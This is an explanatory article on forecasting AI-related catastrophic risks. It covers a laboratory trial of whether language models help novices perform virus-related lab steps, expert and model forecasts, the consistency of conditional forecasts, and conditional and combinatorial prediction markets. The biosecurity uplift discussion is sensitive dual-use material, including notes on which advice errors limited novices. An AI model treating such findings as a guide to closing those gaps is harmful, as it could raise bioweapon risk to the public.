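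AIRO's conditional forecasts also use a different kind of condition. Each model forecasts the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months ahead, then forecasts the risks assuming the score is higher or lower than forecast. When the models assumed a score at their own 75th percentile, their forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That catastrophe would have to kill at least 10% of the world's population, which makes it far larger than the epidemic in the expert study. The 1.42 also can't be compared directly with the experts' factor of five, because a 75th-percentile score is only a mild surprise, while most of the experts thought their condition was years away.

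The models seem to give higher probabilities than people do for the largest risks. Their median for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, and individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Human experts who answered a similar question in May and June gave 2%. All 24 models overestimated rare disasters in the simulated cities that Lee and colleagues used, so the same bias could be raising their forecasts here, but the experts' forecast could equally be too low.

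*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) found that panels of language models can produce risk estimates close to those of human panels. In one comparison, the language models' estimates were closer to a human panel's than two human panels' estimates were to each other, and the process took minutes instead of months. An AI version of the 2025 study could therefore be run quickly, and could include the joint probabilities that the experts' medians leave out. Agreement with the experts still wouldn't show that the forecasts were accurate, particularly if the study was in the models' training data.

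A new run would also need different conditions, because models have already passed the virology test. An AI forecaster with a search tool can find this out, so its forecast conditional on a pass should equal its overall forecast. If it gave 1.5% for the conditional forecast and 0.3% for the overall one, it would be repeating the experts' figures from early 2025 without accounting for the pass.

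## A laboratory trial that checked the experts' forecasts

Nobody can score the experts' epidemic forecasts for 2028 yet, but one step in the argument for a higher risk is easier to test. If language models make epidemics more likely by helping untrained people work with viruses, that help should be measurable in a laboratory. The research nonprofit Active Site ran a trial to measure it in the summer of 2025. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. This is the later panel whose median epidemic forecast for 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

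### A small difference in the wrong direction

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety filters off. The participants worked for eight weeks, without instruction, on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks.

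Five of the 76 people with the internet alone succeeded (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 who also had the models (5.2%). The difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.759), and with so few successes, different outcomes for one or two participants could have reversed it. If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with success rates this low would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

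The group with the models did better on four of the five tasks and on almost every intermediate step. Using the data from all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by about 1.3, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. They added this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, but a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

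### Who predicted it best

Parry and colleagues report the median forecasts of the share of participants who would complete the core tasks. The last column is the second median divided by the first.

| | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Biosecurity experts | between the other groups | between the other groups | – |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
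| Whole panel | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The panel's forecast for the internet group may not have been wrong. If the true success rate had been 12%, five or fewer of the 76 people would have succeeded about 9% of the time. Chance doesn't plausibly explain the other forecast's error. If the true rate had been 27%, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Even if it had been 16%, as the superforecasters predicted, a result that low would have happened in only about one in 280 trials.

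The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. Parry and colleagues resampled the answers many times to see how much this order depended on who happened to take part, and it held in more than three quarters of the samples. However, none of the differences they tested was significant, and both forecasts concern the same trial. A broader score covering 12 questions showed a similar pattern. The 15 most accurate people were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists.

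How the groups rank also depends on what the forecasts are for. The virologists badly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but their two medians imply that AI models multiply the success rate by 1.3, almost exactly what Hong and colleagues estimated from the pooled data. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. A ratio of medians can differ from the typical forecaster's ratio, so this doesn't prove that the virologists understood AI assistance better. But someone who already has a good estimate of a risk without AI, and wants to know how much AI raises it, needs the ratio more than the success rates.

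The participants seem to have shared the panel's optimism. Over the eight weeks, people without the models became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while people with the models became less convinced that the models were helping. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

### Why today's estimate is an average of later ones

Before the trial's result came out, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked respondents how different outcomes would change their estimates of epidemic risk. These answers are conditional forecasts, and they must be consistent with the respondent's current estimate.

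Write R₁, R₂ and so on for the possible results of the trial, exactly one of which will occur. With E for an epidemic, as before, the law of total probability becomes

P(E) = P(R₁) × P(E | R₁) + P(R₂) × P(E | R₂) + …

Each P(E | R) is the estimate the forecaster expects to hold after seeing that result, assuming they learn nothing else relevant. The right-hand side is therefore the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each result is, and today's estimate has to equal that average.

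A forecaster who would raise an estimate after one trial result must be willing to lower it after the other, because the two conditional estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the current one. Suppose a forecaster puts the epidemic risk at 0.3%, gives a 40% chance that a trial finds a large uplift, and would raise the estimate to 0.6% in that case. That result contributes 0.4 × 0.6% = 0.24% to the current estimate. The other 0.06% must come from the 60% chance of no large uplift, so the estimate in that case must be 0.06% / 0.6 = 0.1%.

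People naturally break this rule when they treat an alarming result as a reason to worry but a reassuring one as a reason to wait for better evidence. If the forecaster in the example planned to stay at 0.3% after a disappointing trial, a bettor could again profit without risk by buying a $100 epidemic ticket from them for 30 cents today. The bettor could then sell it back for 60 cents if the trial showed a large uplift, or for 30 cents otherwise.

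The rule limits how a forecaster can *expect* to revise an estimate, but it allows large revisions once the result is known. It also doesn't require equal numbers of people to raise and lower their estimates. Every respondent saw the same trial, and if it showed less benefit from AI assistance than they had expected, they should all have lowered their estimates or left them unchanged.

### What the panel did, and what a proper check would need

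Of the 77 respondents, 65 answered again three months later, after learning the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates of epidemic risk, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median estimate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, although only six of them lowered their estimates.

Respondents could reasonably leave an estimate unchanged if they had expected the trial to fail, or if they think that novices in a laboratory have little to do with epidemics, because the question also covers laboratory accidents. Neither reason applies to a respondent who had expected the models to double the success rate and had said that this would raise the risk.

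The nine increases are harder to explain from the trial alone. Other news during the three months may have raised some forecasts. Respondents also saw each other's forecasts, and someone who started at 0.005% might have moved up after finding that most of the panel was far higher. The range of forecasts narrowed considerably between the two rounds, which fits the second explanation.

A fall in the median from 0.3% to 0.2% is compatible with the averaging rule, but so are many other changes. It would be exactly right for someone who had given a large uplift a 40% chance and planned to move to 0.45% if it happened. For someone who had planned to move to 0.6%, it would be only half the required fall. Parry and colleagues published medians and quartiles, and neither can separate these cases. A check needs three things from each person before the result: the current estimate, a probability for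 every range of results, and an epidemic estimate for each range. Here is what a coherent respondent's answers might look like, with invented numbers:

| Share completing the core tasks with models | Probability | Epidemic risk given that result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 50% | 0.15% | 0.075% |
| 10% to 30% | 35% | 0.3% | 0.105% |
| Over 30% | 15% | 0.8% | 0.12% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.3% |

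If this respondent's current estimate is 0.3%, the answers are coherent. Because the actual result was 5.2%, the organizers can also check whether the respondent moves to 0.15% after learning it. To keep other news from affecting the comparison, they could ask for a new estimate just before revealing the result and another just after, without showing respondents each other's forecasts in between.

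Averaging the panel's answers first wouldn't work, because averages of coherent forecasts can contradict each other. The 65 panelists all reacted to one trial, so they don't provide 65 independent tests of whether revisions are the right size on average. There are also no known true probabilities to compare the panel's revisions with, unlike in the simulated games, where AI systems revised their forecasts too much.

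An AI forecaster could fill in the same table, but a current model may have been trained on the result, so the next trial would be a fairer test.

### If a later trial found a fivefold uplift

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the panel to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of the group with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of the internet group, the panel's median forecast of epidemic risk would be 0.7%. It would be 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded and 0.3% if 5% did.

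A fivefold uplift for novices raises the estimated risk by a factor of only about 2.3. One possible explanation is that novices account for only part of the risk. If a third of the current 0.3% came from people like those in the trial, and their contribution grew in proportion to their success rate, a fivefold uplift would raise the total to 0.7%. A tenfold uplift would raise it to 1.2%, close to the panel's median of 1.3%. The respondents may not have reasoned this way, but their median forecasts are consistent with it.

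These figures are also hard to reconcile with the 1.5% that a different panel gave in the 2025 study if a model matched top virologists on a written test, because evidence that models help people in a laboratory should, if anything, be more alarming than a test score.

These forecasts may also violate the averaging rule. The panel's median after the first trial was 0.2%, but its medians for the three imagined results were 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.3%, and no weighted average of those can be as low as 0.2%. A second disappointing trial, with better models, should lower the estimate. The mismatch is only a warning sign, because medians can break the rule even when each panelist's forecasts follow it, and the figures may come from different rounds of the survey.

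### What mid-2025 models reveal about late-2026 models

The trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. A researcher who helped run it notes, in lessons published by the evaluation organization METR (2026), that four new frontier models came out while the trial was under way. The epidemic question is about 2028, so the result matters only as far as it predicts what much later models will do for novices.

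Better models could change the result a lot if the models in the trial gave wrong advice, but might change little if the obstacle was manual skill, which people learn by practice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organization RAND, found a good deal of wrong advice. It studied one task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a method before doing any manual work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the group with models as choosing correctly. But many of them had requested both right and wrong pieces, and their notebooks showed that 27 people in the group used a wrong combination. Another four used the wrong method. Only 29 people could have succeeded, and 12 of them did.

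Of the people who made the right choices, 41% therefore succeeded, which is high for novices. If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. Doubling the success rate on this one task could roughly double the share completing all three, from 5% to about 10%, if nothing else changed. These estimates are probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

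After learning the 2025 result, the panel forecast that 7% of the group with models would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in one in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, a range that looks too narrow given the reanalysis. Respondents who lowered their epidemic forecasts because they thought manual skill was the main obstacle now have a reason to raise them part of the way back.

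*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on lab inexperience as a protection. One result of the trial supports this. The organizers had expected growing human cells to be difficult without a teacher, but 55% of the internet group and 69% of the group with models managed it. But so few people completed all three core tasks that the sequence was clearly hard. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which someone acting alone would have to obtain.

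Studies of written and computer-based work find much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute also reported that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but their success may not be due to the model, since five people in Active Site's trial completed the core tasks without one.

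No one seems to have published a repeat of the trial with late-2026 models. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still relies on the 2025 trial for its evidence on laboratory work. Active Site intends to run more trials, and METR proposes about two a year in its post. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to organize, so forecasters will often have to estimate current models' abilities from trials of older ones.

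## Conditional prediction markets

In a conditional prediction market, people bet on an outcome, such as a war, but their bets count only if a stated condition is met, such as a new law passing. Otherwise the platform cancels the trades and returns everyone's money. Unlike a survey, the market gives people a financial reason to make good conditional forecasts.

### How a trade estimates a conditional probability

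Suppose a ticket pays $100 if two countries go to war in 2028, on condition that one of them bans exports of AI chips to the other by the end of 2027. A trader who thinks a war would be 10% likely after a ban sees the ticket on sale for $8 and buys it. If there is a ban and then a war, the trader makes $92. If there is a ban but no war, the trader loses $8. If there is no ban, the trader gets the $8 back.

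For a trader who gives the ban a 35% chance, the expected profit is

0.35 × (0.10 × $92 − 0.90 × $8) = $0.70

More generally, the expected profit is P(ban) × [$100 × P(war | ban) − price]. The chance of a ban affects the size of this profit but not whether it is positive. Traders expect to profit by buying below $100 × P(war | ban) and selling above it, so the price should settle near $100 times their combined estimate of P(war | ban). A second market, which cancels its trades if there *is* a ban, gives an estimate of P(war | no ban).

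In a 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson described a version without refunds, for a government deciding whether to move troops. A bank sells a set of four tickets for $1. Each ticket pays $1 in one of four cases: troops move and war follows, troops move without war, troops stay and war follows, or troops stay without war. Exactly one of these will happen, so the set is always worth $1. Traders can swap "troops move and war" tickets for tickets that pay whenever troops move. If ten "troops move and war" tickets trade for three "troops move" tickets, the market's estimate of P(war | troops move) is 30%. Neither kind pays if the troops stay, which has the same effect as a refund.

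The US defense research agency DARPA funded a conditional prediction market. *The Policy Analysis Market*, by Polk, Hanson and colleagues, described the plan in June 2003. Traders would bet on economic, civil and military conditions in the Middle East, and on combinations of them. An expert on Jordan could bet on whether its monarchy would remain stable if Iraq resisted the United States for a long time, without having to forecast the resistance.

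The market was due to open that September. In late July, two senators held a press conference to denounce it as a betting parlor on atrocities, partly because sample screens on its website included the assassination of Yasser Arafat. The Pentagon canceled it within a day, so nobody learned how accurate its prices would have been.

### When a common cause misleads the decision maker

The pseudonymous blogger dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, argued in 2022 that even perfectly accurate conditional prices can give bad advice. The argument has four steps:

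1. A conditional market estimates P(outcome | condition).
2. Someone deciding whether to bring the condition about needs P(outcome | do(condition)).
3. The two can differ if the outcome, or signs of it, make the condition more likely, or if something else influences both.
4. Government decisions often have such links, because governments respond to the same events that produce the outcomes.

The first two steps are fairly uncontroversial, and the third is standard statistics. The economists Wolfers and Zitzewitz had already noted in 2004 that conditional markets don't solve the usual problem of separating correlation from causation. The dispute is mostly about the fourth step and whether a better market design can remove the links.

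In the export ban example, a tense crisis could make both a ban and a war more likely. Here are 1,000 equally likely futures, with invented numbers:

| | Futures with a ban | Wars among them | Futures without a ban | Wars among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 200 | 32 (16%) | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| No crisis | 150 | 3 (2%) | 600 | 15 (2.5%) |
| Total | 350 | 35 (10%) | 650 | 25 (3.8%) |

The ban reduces the risk of war by a fifth, both in a crisis and in calm times. But the correct price of a $100 war ticket is $10 in the market that assumes a ban and only $3.85 in the market that assumes no ban. A minister who compared the two prices would think that a ban makes war more than twice as likely.

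The interventional forecasts weight the war risks in the crisis and calm rows by how common crisis and calm are across all futures. A quarter of futures have a crisis, so imposing the ban whether or not there is a crisis would give a war risk of 0.25 × 16% + 0.75 × 2% = 5.5%. Ruling out the ban would give 6.9%.

This doesn't require any trader to be mistaken about the ban. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) gives an example in which everybody knows that the winner of a US election has no effect on the risk of a nuclear attack, which is 2/7 either way. The correct conditional prices are still 1/3 for one candidate and 1/4 for the other, because whether a hostile foreign leader stays in power affects both the election and the risk.

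Real prices can be hard to interpret for the same reason. In 2022 a play-money market gave an 18% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and an implied 5.4% chance if it didn't. Dynomight thought the danger of the no-fly zone itself was probably the main reason for the gap. But a declaration would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were willing to take risks, and such leaders might have taken other dangerous steps too, so the two prices don't show how much of the gap was due to the no-fly zone itself.

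### Hanson's remedies

Hanson calls this problem "decision selection bias". In his post of that name, he argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the market prices lack. Decision makers should therefore trade in the market or publish what they know. They should also announce exactly when they will decide, and use prices from a short period just before then.

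In the export ban example, these remedies work perfectly. Once traders know there is a crisis, war tickets should cost $16 with a ban and $20 without one. In calm times, they should cost $2 with a ban and $2.50 without one. In both cases, the lower price with a ban correctly indicates that the ban reduces the risk of war.

Real governments may find this harder because the case for an export ban may depend on secret intelligence, which they might not want officials to reveal by trading.

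Hanson also considers harmful bias rare. He plotted a company's possible stock prices with and without its chief executive and found that the bias reversed the market's advice for only a few of the patterns he tried. However, the patterns were simple ovals that he chose, so they can't be used to estimate how often the problem would arise in real government decisions.

Hanson's remedies also depend on having a decision maker, so they apply more naturally to export controls and safety laws than to AI capabilities. No one decides on an announced date whether AI systems can match expert virologists. In a market on the chance of an epidemic given that capability, common causes such as cheap DNA synthesis would still distort the comparison, even if every AI company traded in it.

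### Two coins on Manifold

In Hanson's larger proposal, futarchy, voters would choose a measure of national welfare, and the government would adopt whichever policies the markets expected to raise it. The decision would then depend only on prices, which might seem to solve the problem.

Dynomight argued in 2025 that conditional market prices don't measure the causal effect of a decision, using a thought experiment with two coins that Bolton Bailey then ran as a market on Manifold, a play-money platform. Coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B always landed on the same side, and there was a 59% chance that this side was heads. The organizer would reveal which side Coin B landed on 24 hours before trading closed. The organizer would then flip the coin with the higher closing price, pay out its tickets if it landed heads, and refund tickets for the other coin.

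Before the reveal, coin A was slightly more likely to land heads. But if coin B turned out to be the tails version, its price would collapse, so traders could expect a refund. A ticket on B would count only if B was almost certain to land heads, so it was worth much more than 59 cents. According to the Manifold newsletter's *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, the price of coin B soon rose to about 90%.

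Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, analyzes the test with a decision tree that allows for some chance of the market picking the wrong coin after the reveal. If that chance is 14%, a ticket on B is worth

(0.59 × 0.86) / (0.59 × 0.86 + 0.41 × 0.14) = $0.90

which happens to match the observed price.

Dynomight was right that the early price of B would be misleading, but that price didn't determine any decision. In a passage that Hanson quotes, dynomight acknowledged that the prices did reflect causality by the time the market closed.

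This fits a common defense of futarchy, that the best option only needs the highest price, not an accurate one. A trader may overpay for an option that is far behind, expecting a refund unless better-informed traders push it into first place. But the trader whose bid puts it in first place can't rely on others this way, and should make that bid only if they believe the option is best.

The defense fails if important news could arrive after that bid and before the decision. Dynomight designed a second version in which, each day, there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes immediately and a 1 in 30 chance that the organizer reveals coin B. Either event is equally likely to come first. If the market closes first while B is ahead, B lands heads 59% of the time. If the reveal comes first, B is flipped only if it is the heads version. A ticket on B is therefore worth

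(0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × 0.59) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) = $0.74

compared with 60 cents for A. If the market closes before the reveal, it picks the worse coin.

The loss here is one percentage point, but it could be larger. By the same calculation, B would have the higher price even if its chance of being the heads version were 43%.

Hanson accepts that both versions produce biased prices. He blames the order of events: traders set prices, information arrives, and then someone decides. For the second version, he proposes opening a new market just before each possible decision, with three options: coin A, coin B, or wait. The Manifold newsletter also considers the test artificial, because real decisions rarely come with exact odds and a scheduled revelation. But AI policy may be closer to the test than most decisions are, because a government could easily have to decide on a new rule while it waits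 for the results of a safety evaluation.

A later Manifold experiment used a market to play rock-paper-scissors against one user. The user committed to each move in advance, and the option with the highest price became the market's move. The market won 4–3, but random moves would win such a match about half the time, so the result is hardly evidence for futarchy.

### Could a market create its own misleading correlations?

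Critics of futarchy have since made a stronger argument. They say traders' beliefs about what a decision means could create a common cause even if none exists outside the market.

Their example is a giant bronze bull in Times Square that costs half a billion dollars and does slightly more harm than good. Suppose traders believe that the market will approve the bull mainly when the economy is strong. Approval is then a sign of a strong economy, which makes tickets conditional on approval more valuable.

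For example, suppose national welfare is 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, both are equally likely, and the statue reduces welfare by 1. If traders expect approval in 80% of good times and 20% of bad times, expected welfare is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 − 1 = 89 given approval, and 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60 given rejection. The market therefore approves the statue, although the statue makes everyone worse off. For the same reason, a market could reject a useful emergency measure, such as a bailout, because approving it would suggest that a crisis is coming.

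But the example assumes the correlation without fully explaining it. If the approval price were always 29 points higher, the market would approve the statue every time, and approval would convey no information. Approval can be evidence about the economy only if some traders know things that prices don't yet reflect. Hanson wants prices to reflect that knowledge before the decision. The argument does show that letting the market decide isn't enough to ensure this, but it is unclear how large the bias would be in practice.

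### Randomized decisions and their cost

Randomizing the decision removes the common cause. In a scheme dynomight describes, a government rolls a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, bettors get their money back and the government decides however it likes, including by following the market prices. If it lands on 20, the bets count and a coin flip decides the policy. The coin flip is independent of crises and the state of the economy, so the conditional price equals the interventional forecast.

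The bets must count only when the decision is made at random. In the bronze bull example, if all the other bets counted too, a coin flip in 5% of cases would reduce the misleading gap only from 29 points to 27.5.

Few governments would want to decide on an export ban at random. Hanson's post *Decision Selection Bias* instead suggests randomly rejecting only about 5% of the proposals that the market would otherwise have accepted. This should give good estimates of what happens without a policy, but the estimates of what happens with it could still be biased. Hanson also suggests letting bets count only when a vote is very close, since the result is then almost random.

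Randomization also makes trading less attractive, because traders have to commit money to bets that will probably never count. With the 20-sided die, the coin flip has only a 2.5% chance of selecting any given policy. Someone who pays $8 for a war ticket worth $10 would have an expected profit of 5 cents, while the same $8 would earn 32 cents in a year at 4% interest.

Manipulation becomes cheaper at the same time. Suppose an export ban would cost a chip company $1 billion, and making the ban look dangerous would stop it in 80% of the cases where the government decides freely. The company's expected gain would be 0.95 × 0.8 × $1 billion = $760 million. Its bets would count only 2.5% of the time, so even if it lost its whole stake whenever they did, it could bet about $30 billion before its expected loss exceeded that gain. Other traders could profit by betting against it, but they would also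 have to tie up large sums for a small chance of a return.

### AI markets and unlikely conditions

Most AI markets are about the AI industry and don't link AI to biosecurity or war. An analysis in Asterisk (2026), by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, covers markets up to March 2026 on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest real-money platforms. It counts a few dozen AI markets on questions such as which company will have the top model on a certain date, with a total trading volume of $25 million. By comparison, 2,821 markets on risks such as military strikes and bank failures had a volume of $3.8 billion. Some of the AI markets are also poor guides to capability. Kalshi's weekly market on the best AI, for example, relies on a ranking by user votes.

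Metaculus, where people forecast without betting money, has tried conditional questions about the effects of policies. Asterisk reports that potential users haven't adopted such forecasts and that forecasters face serious technical barriers.

The accuracy of popular markets is not evidence that small ones are accurate. On Kalshi and Polymarket, higher trading volume was associated with better accuracy in markets that lasted at least 90 days, but not significantly in shorter ones. Even unconditional markets on health questions have attracted little money. Kalshi's weekly COVID markets in 2021 averaged about $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, one of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed a certain level, which they did.

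Conditions, especially unlikely ones, make this worse. In the export ban example, the trader's expected profit was 70 cents on an $8 ticket when the ban had a 35% chance. With a 2% chance, it would be 4 cents. On a platform that pays no interest, the trade would beat a 4% savings account only if the ban had at least a 16% chance. If the money were tied up for five years, the ban would need at least an 87% chance. Many of the conditions that matter most for AI policy are either unlikely or years away, so traders could leave even a badly wrong price uncorrected.

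There are also too many possible conditional questions for traders to cover. Hanson points out that their number grows with the square of the number of events. A hundred events give nearly 10,000 questions of the form "how likely is this event if that one happens?", and most would have no traders.

### One market for every combination

Combinatorial markets address both problems by replacing separate conditional markets with one market covering every combination of events. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025), a post on Manifold, argues that this would be better than canceling bets.

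Part of the advantage is that traders need much less money. Instead of paying $8 in cash for the war ticket, a trader could pay with eight tickets that each pay $1 if there is a ban. If the ban has a 2% chance, those eight tickets cost 16 cents. The expected profit is still only 4 cents, but that is now a 25% return, the same as if the ban were certain. The same method would reduce the cost of randomized decisions. Rare conditions would still be less profitable to research than likely ones, because a trader would have to buy many tickets to earn back the cost of a week's work.

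*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes how such markets could work even with few traders. An automated market maker stores a probability for every combination of events, and anyone can change these probabilities at any time. The logarithmic version pays traders by the same rule as the arbitrage metric of Paleka and colleagues. A trader who moves the probability of the combination that happens from p to q earns b × ln(q/p), where b sets the size of the bets.

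Suppose the market starts with the probabilities from the export ban example, and b is $100. A trader who thinks the chance of war after a ban is 20%, instead of 10%, makes this change:

| Combination | Before | After | Trader's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban and war | 3.5% | 7% | +$69.31 |
| Ban, no war | 31.5% | 28% | −$11.78 |
| War, no ban | 2.5% | 2.5% | $0 |
| Neither | 62.5% | 62.5% | $0 |

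The trader neither gains nor loses anything if there is no ban, so the refund is built in. The overall chance of war rises automatically from 6% to 9.5%, because all the prices come from one probability distribution and are therefore always coherent. With separate markets, someone would have to notice that the overall price no longer fits the conditional one and bet against the difference.

A sponsor has to cover the market maker's possible losses, but these grow slowly with the number of combinations. If every combination starts out equally likely, the maximum loss is b times the natural logarithm of that number. With b at $100, that is $139 for two yes-or-no events and $1,386 for 20.

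Computation is the tighter limit, because 20 yes-or-no events have about a million combinations and 30 have about a billion. In *Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2008), Hanson considers the method easy to implement for up to millions of numbers but describes many unsolved computing problems beyond that.

Laboratory evidence supports the approach on a small scale. While preparing the Policy Analysis Market, Polk and colleagues tested two combinatorial designs on groups of students, and both outperformed separate markets. *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida, 2009) used six participants and up to eight yes-or-no variables, which have 256 combinations. Real questions about AI and war are much less tidy than these laboratory problems.

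Coherent prices can still mislead a decision maker, as the export ban example shows. A combinatorial market could address this by including the crisis as a third event, just as an AI forecaster can include background facts in its conditions. A minister could then combine the prices for crisis and calm times to get the correct 5.5% and 6.9%. Anders_H considered this approach in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* but thought it impractical, partly because it would need many separate markets. A combinatorial market makes that manageable for a modest number of common causes, but Anders_H also expected people to disagree about what those causes are.

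## Breaking a catastrophe into steps

Pairing each of a hundred events with every other gives nearly 10,000 conditional questions, so forecasters of a remote catastrophe must choose which nearer events to ask about. In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute paper, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find these events, using the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100 as their example. A conditional tree starts with today's probability of the catastrophe, splits on whether a nearer event happens, and gives a revised probability on each branch.

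Interviewers spent about an hour with each of three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each person estimated the chance of extinction, then named events that would raise the estimate a lot if they happened by certain dates, usually 2030, 2050 and 2070. The events had to be at least 10% likely. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise criteria and offered a $1,000 prize for ideas that led to the best ones. One question asks whether AI systems will severely restrict people's lives in some country by 2030, for instance by keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election.

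Eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each question. They then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The survey software flagged answers that implied the event and extinction together were more likely than extinction alone, a mistake that even these superforecasters often made at first.

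### The value of an answer

A question is informative if its answer is likely to change the forecast a lot. McCaslin and colleagues measure this by the value of information, which is the average size of the change that the forecaster expects. The size of a change from a current probability q to a revised probability p is KL(p, q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Lee and colleagues used the same formula to score forecasts of rare events, with the true probability as p and the forecast as q. With U for the ultimate outcome and C for the nearer event, the value of information is

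VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C), P(U))

Someone who is almost sure that U won't happen can't learn much from any question. The researchers therefore divide the result by its maximum, the value of learning U itself:

−P(U) log₂ P(U) − P(not U) log₂ P(not U)

Take the invented forecaster who puts the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 1.4%. Here are two questions that might change this estimate:

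| Question | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | VOI | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI systems have the virology capability? | 60% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.0032 | 3.1% |
| Will someone cause a small outbreak on purpose first? | 1% | 10% | 1.3% | 0.0017 | 1.6% |

The small outbreak would raise the risk sevenfold, but it is so unlikely that the question about it is only about half as informative as the question about the capability.

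The calculation uses only the forecaster's own probabilities, so a forecaster who wrongly believes in a strong link will rate a useless question as informative. For small changes in the forecast, a question's calculated value grows roughly with the square of the change. In the simulated games of Lee and colleagues, AI forecasters revised their forecasts by 17 points on average when 7 would have been right. A forecaster who exaggerated every revision in that proportion would overestimate the value of questions by a factor of about six.

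### Interview questions and popular questions

The superforecasters rated 13 of the interview questions and ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions about events by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

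The best question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual. It scored 6.3% of the maximum. The best popular question, which scored 0.28%, was whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence.

The comparison somewhat favors the interview questions, because the researchers chose most of them for their scores in the one-minute round but chose the comparison questions for their popularity. Two interview questions drawn at random from the bottom half scored 0.02% and 0.26%, within the range of the popular ones, so the filtering may have mattered as much as the interviews. But the filtering wasn't reliable, since it had originally eliminated the question that scored best. With only eight raters, one extreme answer can also dominate an average.

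On average, the superforecasters thought that large-scale deaths with an ineffectual response would multiply the extinction risk by 23. An event with probability p can multiply a risk by at most 1/p, so at least one superforecaster must have given this event a chance of about 4% or less. The interviewers noticed that the experts also often proposed dramatic, improbable events, despite the 10% rule.

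A separate panel of 11 experts who were worried about AI disagreed with the superforecasters about biology. The superforecasters rated a question on whether extinction-level pathogens will be feasible by 2030 at 1.4% of the maximum, and thought a "yes" would nearly double the risk of extinction from AI. The experts rated the same question at 0.2%. But only four to six experts answered each question, so this is weak evidence of a real difference.

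### Six factors and their product

A conditional tree helps forecasters decide what to watch for, but they still have to judge the risk on each branch as a whole. Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, instead divides the catastrophe itself into stages. The model covers epidemics that individuals or very small groups cause deliberately, and multiplies six factors to get the expected deaths per year:

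- the number of people with the relevant education and money
- the share of them with the technical skill
- the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a completed attempt causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths
- the number of deaths in such an epidemic

Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups. Multiplying the central estimates in each row gives the chance of a capable attempt per year. The last column repeats the calculation for a scenario where AI helps with both technical skills and planning.

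| Group | People | Skill | Practical success | Would try, per year | Attempt today | Attempt with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20% | 67% | 0.3 per million | 0.60% | 1.2% |
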